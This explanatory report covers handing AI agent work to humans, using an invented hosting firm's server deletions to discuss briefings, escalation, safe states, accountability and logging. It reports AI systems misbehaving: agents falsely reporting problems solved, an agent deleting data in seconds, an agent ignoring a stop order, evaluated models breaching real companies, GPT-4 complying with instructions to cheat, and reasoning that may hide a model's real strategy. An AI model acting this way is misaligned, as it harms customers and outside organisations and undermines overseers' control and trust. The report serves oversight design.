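A fallback prevents some losses while nobody is in control, but the person who takes over still needs a good briefing. The best-known evidence on briefings comes from *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014). The researchers introduced I-PASS, the handoff format described earlier, to trainee doctors on the children's wards of nine hospitals. Across 10,740 admissions, they compared the rates of errors and injuries before and after the change:

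| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% fewer |

The spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement didn't depend on longer conversations.

A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, because the hospitals might have improved anyway. If the later patients had been healthier, injuries that better care could not have prevented might have fallen too, but these did not change significantly, which makes that explanation less likely. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, so the programme didn't work equally well everywhere.

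The hospitals also introduced the format together with training, observation by senior doctors, feedback and a campaign to keep staff using it. The study can't show how much each contributed. A software firm that copied only the five headings could not expect the same results.

The headings still suit an agent's briefing fairly well. For the customer's erasure, the engineer might receive this (the details are invented):

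| Part of I-PASS | What a doctor gives | What the engineer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How unstable the patient is | "Risk of permanent data loss. Erasure of 4620 on hold since 2.01 pm." |
| Patient summary | Diagnosis, history and treatment so far | "Customer asked for immediate erasure. Server off, disk intact, €25 refund paid." |
| Action list | Tasks to do, with times and owners | "Engineer: get a sound backup. Then erase the disk and email the customer." |
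| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen and how to respond | "If a second backup fails, keep the hold and ask the customer what she needs." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiving doctor restates the case and asks questions | The engineer states what she will do next, and software compares it with the hold |

The action list and contingency plan carry over most easily, because the engineer can act on them without reading the history. The severity needs more care, because an executor that has misunderstood a closure will also misjudge its urgency, whereas a doctor can judge how ill a patient looks. Software should therefore set the severity from the pending action and its deadline.

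The last part also works differently, because a departing doctor can answer the receiving doctor's questions from what she saw, while the executor can answer only from its records. The engineer should therefore be able to open the backup service's record directly from the briefing.

I-PASS also has no separate place to record what is uncertain, which in this case is whether the customer needs any of the damaged files.

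### Escalation in customer service

In customer service, a takeover usually begins when an AI agent transfers a customer to a human employee, which companies call escalation. The employee may have to take over before an order ships or before the customer gives up.

*τ²-bench* (Barres and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, includes a tool for transferring a customer to a person. The agent writes a summary of the customer's problem, and the tool returns "Transfer successful". No employee receives the summary. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent transfers the right cases, but not whether a person could take over using the summary. A real company needs to measure both, and its tool should not report success until an employee has accepted the case.

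An agent also has to recognise that it needs help. A rule to transfer customers whose problems the agent can't solve probably wouldn't work when the agent falsely reports a problem as solved, as Advani's airline agents often did. The company needs transfer triggers that don't depend on the agent's opinion, such as a promised refund that the payment system has no record of.

Agents sometimes ask for help when uncertain. The strongest models in Li's tests usually did so when they couldn't check an action. But a promise of verification made one model ask less often, so the wording of an agent's instructions can affect how often it escalates.

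An agent should escalate selectively because employees have limited time. In an invented example, if the hosting firm's intake agent passed on 20 of its 200 daily requests and each took an employee ten minutes, the work would take 3 hours 20 minutes a day. If it passed on 60, the work would take 10 hours, and urgent cases would wait behind trivial ones. The firm should also let customers ask for a person directly, since they may notice that the agent has misunderstood them before any software detects it.

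### Coding and operations work

Agents that write code or run computer systems can cause harm much faster than a person can respond. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, barely enough time to read the command, let alone understand it. Bainbridge had already argued that when a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The equivalent for an agent is to block the deletion or make it reversible, since an alert would come too late.

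Summer Yue's first attempt to stop her email agent failed at the last stage, acting, because she sent the order to the model that was causing the problem. A stop button should instead cut off the agent's access to its tools, whatever the model does next.

When a coding agent gets stuck after hours of work on a private copy of the code, there may be no deadline. The person taking over then spends most of the time understanding the situation. The tests in which one model took over from another suggest that a briefing should start with the current state and give the history later, though they don't show how much time this would save a person.

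### A procedure for H5

The hosting firm can combine these lessons in five steps.

1. Reach a safe state first.

`delete_server` should put the erasure on hold as soon as the backup service withdraws its confirmation. The tool should do this itself because the executor might have failed. The hold removes the 15-minute deadline, so even an engineer who needs 23 minutes can save the files.

Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, and a server that stops halfway through moving a customer's data may leave two incomplete copies. The firm has to choose a safe state for each stage of a job and test that the software can reach it. Putting an erasure on hold also keeps data that the customer wanted erased, so someone must review the hold the same day. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, a condition that a pending erasure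 meets much better than an aircraft in flight does.

2. Hand over early.

The executor should alert the engineer when two records conflict or when the same step fails twice, without trying a series of repairs first. If a job has a deadline that nobody can pause, the software should alert her while there is still enough time for a slow takeover, which is at least 19 minutes on the earlier figures. If a job would start with less time than that, the firm should make sure she is ready beforehand or not start it.

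The firm can also borrow the availability check from the UN regulation. At the start of each shift, the software could send the engineer a test alert. If she doesn't answer it, the executor may continue reversible work but not order immediate erasures.

3. State what is done, unfinished and uncertain.

The briefing can use the same fixed, open and uncertain entries that the software would build for a replacement executor. For a person, it should fit on one screen, with the current state and the decision she has to make at the top. It should also link to the full log.

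4. Get acknowledgement.

Opening the message shows only that the engineer has noticed the alert, so she should accept the job by choosing her next step from a list, such as "make a new backup" or "ask the customer". If she chooses "erase now" while the backup is still damaged, the software should show her the conflict and keep the hold.

Until she accepts, the executor remains assigned to the job but may only maintain the safe state. Once she accepts, the software gives her the access rights she needs, removes the executor's and cancels any commands the executor has queued. The executor should get the job back only when she deliberately returns it with her own briefing. The UN regulation similarly prevents the driver from reactivating the system after a minimum risk manoeuvre until the engine is restarted.

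5. Name a fallback in case nobody answers.

The firm might use this schedule (the times are invented):

| Time after the first alert | What happens if nobody has accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The software puts the erasure on hold and alerts the on-call engineer |
| 4 minutes | It phones her |
| 10 minutes | It phones a second engineer |
| 30 minutes | It phones the head of operations and tells the customer about the delay |
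| Any later time | The hold stays in place |

Under the schedule, the erasure never goes ahead just because people are slow to respond. Where possible, each step should use a different way of reaching someone, because a chat service outage would block every message sent through it.

The firm should rehearse all this with dummy closures, including at night, and time each stage separately. If the engineer takes nine minutes to notice an alert at three in the morning, a phone call might help, but rewriting the briefing won't. If she notices quickly but then spends 15 minutes reading, the briefing needs work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The engineer could likewise complete one ordinary closure herself each week, so that she has recent practice whenever she has to take over.

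## Assigning responsibility and tracing failures

When the on-call engineer accepts a stuck closure at H5, she becomes responsible for it. But the executor finishes most of the 200 daily closures without her taking over, and the firm's register lists nobody as responsible for H1, H2 or H3. If one of those closures destroys a customer's data, the firm has to work out who should have prevented it and which handoff failed.

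### When one party acts and another answers

Neogi and colleagues, in a paper about new kinds of aircraft, describe an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one party may carry out an activity but another is responsible for the outcome. For example, an automatic mode might hold such an aircraft in a hover while the pilot remains responsible for its safety.

The hazard analysis looked for such mismatches between the executor and the engineer. But some mismatch is unavoidable with an AI agent, because the executor can delete servers while a person has to be accountable for what it does.

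That person then has to monitor the agent, which takes time and information. Neogi and colleagues report a simulation by researchers at Penn State in which several human and machine agents ran a day of cookie deliveries, making 60 flights with five small electric aircraft. One aircraft had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight unless someone noticed. The researchers tried several forms of monitoring, and none detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on which agents had the information and when they checked. Monitoring also added to everyone's workload, and busy agents put it off until it was too late to help.

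People under pressure tend to drop checks because a missed check usually has no visible consequence, whereas a late delivery does. Airlines deal with this by making monitoring an explicit part of a crew's duties. The hosting firm should likewise set aside time for monitoring.

The type of check matters too. Suppose the person responsible for the executor reads ten of the day's 200 closures, chosen at random. At the invented rate used earlier, one wrong deletion every 13 days, she would find one about every 260 days. A program that compares every deletion with the backup service's records could find each one the same day, so she would do better to run it and spend her reading time on unusual closures.

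### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people often blame whoever was at the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that this can happen even when the operator had little control over the system. The operator then becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and so protecting the reputation of the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

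One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let water drain out. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators also had to infer one important water level from the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

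Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on operators drew attention away from others who had more control over the conditions. Designers had left important readings out of the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

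Elish's cases are well-known accidents chosen to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced. An operator can also deserve some of the blame, as the Uber operator did for streaming a video.

The hosting firm's engineer could easily end up in this position. If the firm sends her 200 approval requests a day and gives her 40 seconds for each, she will eventually approve a bad one. An incident report could then accurately record that she approved the deletion, and the firm might retrain her without changing the approval screen.

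### Why a named person should still answer

If the system is blamed and no one is named, nobody has a duty to look for faults before a customer finds them, or to make sure they are repaired. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia argue that each agent needs an identifiable person or organisation to answer for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on what it can do.

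Reid and colleagues suggest linking each agent to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. At the hosting firm, the executor's owner would be someone who can rewrite its instructions or switch it off, rather than the on-call engineer, who can do neither. They also recommend assigning accountability by role in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake afterwards.

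An owner can become a crumple zone too. The owner at the hosting firm can decide whether to use the language model for deletions, but she can't retrain it and may have no say in when its supplier replaces it. The firm can check for this by asking whether she could have found and stopped the problem with the time, information and access she had. If she couldn't, the firm has to give her what she lacked or move the responsibility to someone more senior.

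### How the form of an instruction affects honesty

Responsibility can also weaken at the sender's end. Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in Nature in 2025. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises the results. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher numbers earned them more money. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine do it:

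| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported it themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine exactly what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player's records to train the machine | About half |
| They set a goal on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

Participants cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie. Someone who wrote "if the die shows 2, report 6" had plainly ordered a false report, whereas someone who moved a slider towards profit could leave the details to the machine. Some of those who used the slider may not have thought they were cheating, but that is also a way a vague instruction weakens responsibility.

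The task is a game with small stakes, although the institute cites studies in which people's behaviour in the game reflected real dishonesty, such as fare dodging. The exact percentages probably wouldn't carry over to a workplace, but the order of the conditions is more likely to, because a manager can also benefit from a result without having asked for the method used to get it.

In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers gave these to both people and language models to carry out. Nearly all the human and machine agents followed honest instructions. They differed when the instruction was to cheat as much as possible:

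| Task | People who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Most of the human agents refused to do what the sender wanted, even though they could earn a bonus for doing it. Replacing a human receiver with a model can therefore remove an unwritten safeguard. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern. These are old models, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a line in the user's instructions forbidding cheating in that specific task, but it didn't stop all cheating.

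At the hosting firm, a manager might tell the planning agent to "keep refunds below €3,000 this month". The agent could meet that target by underpaying customers, although nobody asked it to. The instruction "Refund every unused day in full, and report the monthly total" would give it much less room to do so. The firm should record who set each goal and hold that person responsible for the foreseeable ways an agent could meet it.

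### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and a Canadian ruling on a chatbot each deal with a different part of the problem.

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems to record events automatically and to let people oversee, override and stop them. Organisations that use the systems, called deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the systems and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

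The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The hosting firm's agents probably fall outside the high-risk class, but the requirement that overseers have authority as well as training is still worth copying, so that an engineer who sees a bad deletion can stop it.

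The Automated Vehicles Act sets out when responsibility moves during a takeover. While an authorised self-driving system is in control, the person who could take over, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company behind the system is accountable to the regulator instead. If the car signals the person to take over, the protection lasts until a transition period ends, and the car must be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. The person is then responsible for the driving again. The government aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

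The hosting firm can use a stricter rule at H5 and transfer responsibility only when the engineer accepts the job. It can wait because a paused erasure does little harm, whereas a car on a public road can't wait indefinitely for a driver.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a customer who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply after buying his ticket, contradicting another page on the airline's website. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known which part of the website to trust.

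The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a hosting firm whose agent wrongly promises a refund. In all three cases, legal responsibility falls on a person or company, not on the software. None of the cases settles who inside the company should be responsible, so the firm has to decide that itself.

### How control shrinks between organisations

Naming an owner works best when that person's employer controls every agent involved. Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers, according to the rules that all the agents share. The examples here are invented:

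| Tier | Who sets the rules | At the hosting firm | What the firm can do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Its own intake, planning and executor agents | Read every log and change or stop any agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under a shared agreement | A supplier's agent runs the backups under contract | Read its own logs and request the supplier's under the contract |
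| Open environments | Nobody | A customer's personal AI agent writes to the intake agent | Change its own agents and treat the other agent as untrusted |

Even with full control, a firm can fail to trace an action to a person. Reid and colleagues list three causes: several people or agents may share one set of credentials, an agent may serve many people without recording whom each task was for, or the firm may have no list linking agents to their owners. Existing technology can fix all three. For example, if the hosting firm starts four executors under one account, it should give each its own identity.

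Under a shared agreement, each organisation holds only part of the record. If the supplier's log shows "backup complete" at 2.05 pm and the firm's log shows that the message never arrived, nobody can identify the failure from one log alone. Reid and colleagues recommend a common system of identities and a shared log that reveals any tampering. Each organisation would also sign its own entries with a cryptographic key, so that it couldn't later deny having written them, although a signature doesn't prove that an entry is true.

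Actions also become harder to undo. In one example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, several days earlier, so it agrees to a price that the company no longer allows. The fault is in the buyer's system, but the seller has a deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The agreement could have required a confirmation before the sale and a cooling-off period after it.

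On the open internet, a firm may be unable to find out who is behind an agent. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents. An agent that breaks a promise can return under another name. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials.

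The hosting firm's most practical response is to limit the actions an unknown agent can trigger. For instance, it can let a customer's agent request a closure but require the customer to confirm it through her own account.

### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, AI models under evaluation entered the systems of companies unconnected to the tests. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic had disclosed three such incidents, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six involved in the incidents, and that four of those runs affected the same organisation.

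The models were doing exercises that test hacking skills by having them search for hidden information. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models came across real systems on the internet and mistook them for part of the exercise. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after learning of OpenAI's disclosure.

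Several parties had some control over what happened:

- Anthropic supplied the models. It had deliberately switched off the monitoring and misuse filters that it uses for public releases, although the models kept their safety training. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and identified the three incidents by the next day.
- Irregular was Anthropic's evaluation partner. Anthropic notified it on 27 July, along with the affected organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration inside a third party's evaluation environment.
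- The three affected organisations had no part in setting up the tests. Anthropic was able to reach two of them.

This is Anthropic's account, and its partner might describe the division of duties differently. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is compatible with its explanation of the cause, because although a partner's mistake may have opened the connection, a developer that runs a model without its usual safeguards has good reason to do its own check of the connection.

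In Reid and colleagues' terms, the developer and its partner worked under federated governance, with some agreement between them. The misconfiguration put the models in an open environment, where they affected companies that hadn't agreed to anything. Those companies could read their own logs, but they couldn't see the models' instructions or stop the tests.

Anthropic distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own testing. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, again with its cyber safeguards off, but the internet access was deliberate. A better check of the configuration would therefore not have helped. Whoever decided how much to let the model do with that access should answer for that decision.

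In OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, described earlier, another arrangement was supposed to isolate the agents. In each case, an evaluator relied on a boundary or limit that failed. Before the next test, the parties could name one person who must confirm what the model can reach and another who can stop the run at any hour. They could also agree on who will contact an outside victim.

The dates also show that a failure can go unnoticed even when there are records of it. Anthropic had the transcripts of the April runs for about three months before it found the problem in them, although finding it took about a day once it looked.

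### What a log must hold

Reid and colleagues distinguish three problems in tracing a failure from a log: the log has gaps, the log is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out, or there was no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the failure. Better logging helps most with gaps, but it can also show that a failure had no single cause, which may protect an engineer from taking all the blame.

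To reconstruct a handoff at the hosting firm, an investigator would need the following:

| What the log holds | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The record as the sender wrote it and as the receiver got it | Whether software changed or cut the message on the way |
| All the text the receiver was working from, including any summary made by compaction | What the receiver could have known |
| A separate ID for each running agent, with its model version and instructions | Which of four identical executors acted, and under what rules |
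| The person or team the task was for | Who answers for it |
| The permissions, conditions and approvals in force at that moment | Whether the action was allowed |
| Each tool request, with its key and the reply | What happened outside the agent |
| What the approval screen displayed | What the engineer could have noticed |
| The time each party accepted the job | When responsibility moved |

Every entry for a closure should carry the same closure number, and all the times should come from one clock. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether the backup failed before or after the engineer approved the deletion.

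The software around the agents should write the log, and the agents should not be able to change it. An agent's own account is still worth keeping as a lead. Reid and colleagues call a model's written reasoning one of the best tools for understanding its decisions, but warn that the model may follow a different strategy from the one it writes down.

Full logs contain a lot of customers' private data, which the firm is also trying to protect. The firm can restrict who reads the logs, store account numbers in place of names where that is enough, and set a date for erasing them. That date should leave time for problems that are discovered late, since a firm that erased its logs after 30 days could not have investigated an April incident in July.

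Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether the logs are good enough by asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a sample of finished jobs. The firm can measure how long this takes and how many handoffs the reviewers miss. The test can reveal missing fields in the logs before a customer loses data.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Suppose the hosting firm deletes server 4688 without a backup (all the details are invented). The log shows this sequence:

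1. The intake agent's record says not to delete the server until the backup service confirms a backup.
2. The planning agent's record says "Delete 4688. Backup confirmation pending."
3. The executor asks for approval without mentioning the backup.
4. The engineer approves the request after 35 seconds.
5. `delete_server` deletes the server and reports success.

The most obvious fault is that the planning agent weakened the condition at step 2. The executor also left out a relevant fact, the approval screen didn't show the backup's status, and the tool had no check of its own. Correcting any one of these faults could have saved the data.

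The firm can test some of the explanations by replaying the saved records against a dummy tool. If the executor requests the deletion in 18 of 20 runs with the saved record but in none after someone restores the words "do not delete", the missing words led to the requests. The firm can't replay the engineer's decision this way because she now knows how the case ended, but it can show the same screen to a colleague who doesn't.

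Investigating every failure by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who and When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

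The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This identifies a single error in each log, but it favours errors early in the chain, as NASA's definition of "root cause" did for the Mars Climate Orbiter. For server 4688, the benchmark's definition would point to the planning agent's record. The firm might still benefit more from adding a check to `delete_server`, which would also stop deletions that begin with other mistakes.

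Zhang and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and before, so current ones may well do better. In October 2026, Pitre and colleagues still listed the difficulty of locating the responsible agent or step among the field's problems. Their own results are for the easier task of identifying the kinds of error in a failed discussion. They had three people label each of 200 failed discussions and settled the differences. Their automated labels scored 0.91 against the agreed labels for broad categories of error and 0.84 for narrower ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

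The human annotators didn't fully agree among themselves either. Their labels overlapped by 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the narrow ones. These figures use a different scale from the earlier pair, so the two pairs aren't directly comparable. Pitre and colleagues also allowed several labels per discussion, because a failure often begins with one mistake and continues through others. An automated investigator that must name one culprit will sometimes give a precise answer when no single answer is correct.

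They also trained a program to warn of some errors before a discussion ends. It uses changes in the agents' answers and their confidence, but not their messages, so their arguments can't sway it the way the rogue agents' reasoning swayed METR's AI-assisted analysis. The program caught nearly all the errors it was meant to detect, but it was trained on only 304 debates, and a chain like the hosting firm's produces different signals.

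For now, the hosting firm can use a model to search a long log and suggest where to look. A person should then check the suggestion against the records and, where possible, a replay. A method that names the wrong agent nearly half the time is useful for starting an investigation but a poor basis for disciplining the person who owns that agent.

### Who answers for H1 to H5

The hosting firm can now fill in the names that its register left blank. It needs to give each person a way to change the handoff and something specific to monitor (the roles are invented):

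| Handoff | Who answers | What they can change | What they monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: intake to planning | Head of customer service | The ticket form and the intake agent's instructions | A weekly sample of tickets, for customers' conditions that the record left out |
| H2: planning to executor | Automation lead | Both agents' instructions, and whether they run at all | Conditions that differ between the H1 and H2 records |
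| H3: executor to tools | Platform lead | The tools' checks and the executor's access rights | Deletions with no matching backup, and repeated refunds |
| H4: executor to engineer, for approval | Head of operations for the process; the engineer for her decision on the facts shown | The number of requests, the screen and the staffing; the engineer can refuse | Missed test requests and the time spent on each |
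| H5: executor to engineer, for takeover | Automation lead until the engineer accepts; the engineer afterwards | The automation lead can hold the job; the engineer gets full access when she accepts | Time from alert to acceptance, and jobs that nobody has accepted |

At H4, the engineer is responsible if she approves a deletion when the screen shows that the backup has failed. If the status is false or missing, the head of operations is responsible. If the head of operations asked for a better screen and the firm refused to pay for it, whoever refused is responsible.

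The automation lead has duties at both H2 and H5, and she can't always be available. Her deputy needs the same duty to watch the executor and the same access to stop it. Before she goes on holiday, they should test that the deputy's access works.
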